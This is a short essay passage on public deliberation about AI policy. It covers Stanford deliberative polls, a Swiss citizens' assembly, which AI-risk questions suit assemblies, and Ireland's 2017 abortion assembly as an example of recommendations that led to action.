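- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, as well as control groups. They discussed a Colorado law on software that makes predictions or decisions about consumers.
- In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and use AI agents. Stanford FSI reports that Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were involved.
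- That same month, 40 people took part in an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. They produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which also includes a survey of 734 residents.

The two American polls show that organizers can put complicated questions about AI to ordinary people, but they dealt with technology that companies already sell, so they don't show what people would decide about superintelligence. In another deliberative poll, described by Stanford CDDRL, participants considered whether governments should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive overall after learning about the cases. This is a reason to doubt Torres's prediction that the public would reject AI if asked, although none of these uses threatens human survival.

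In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) asks which questions suit a citizens' assembly. An assembly would be a poor way to decide how much computing power makes a model dangerous, because members would mostly have to accept the experts' figure. It would be better suited to deciding how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster medical progress. Members could hear from Bengio, Narayanan and someone who shares Zuckerberg's hopes, then choose whether to stop, slow or continue AI development.

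Their choice would matter only if somebody with power had agreed to act on it. OpenAI was a partner in one assembly, whose agenda 1,000 Americans helped to set, and published a report on the results, according to a speech on the website of Taiwan's PDIS. Publishing a report doesn't commit a company to building anything differently. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The members couldn't change the law themselves, but parliament called a referendum, and voters removed the ban the following year.
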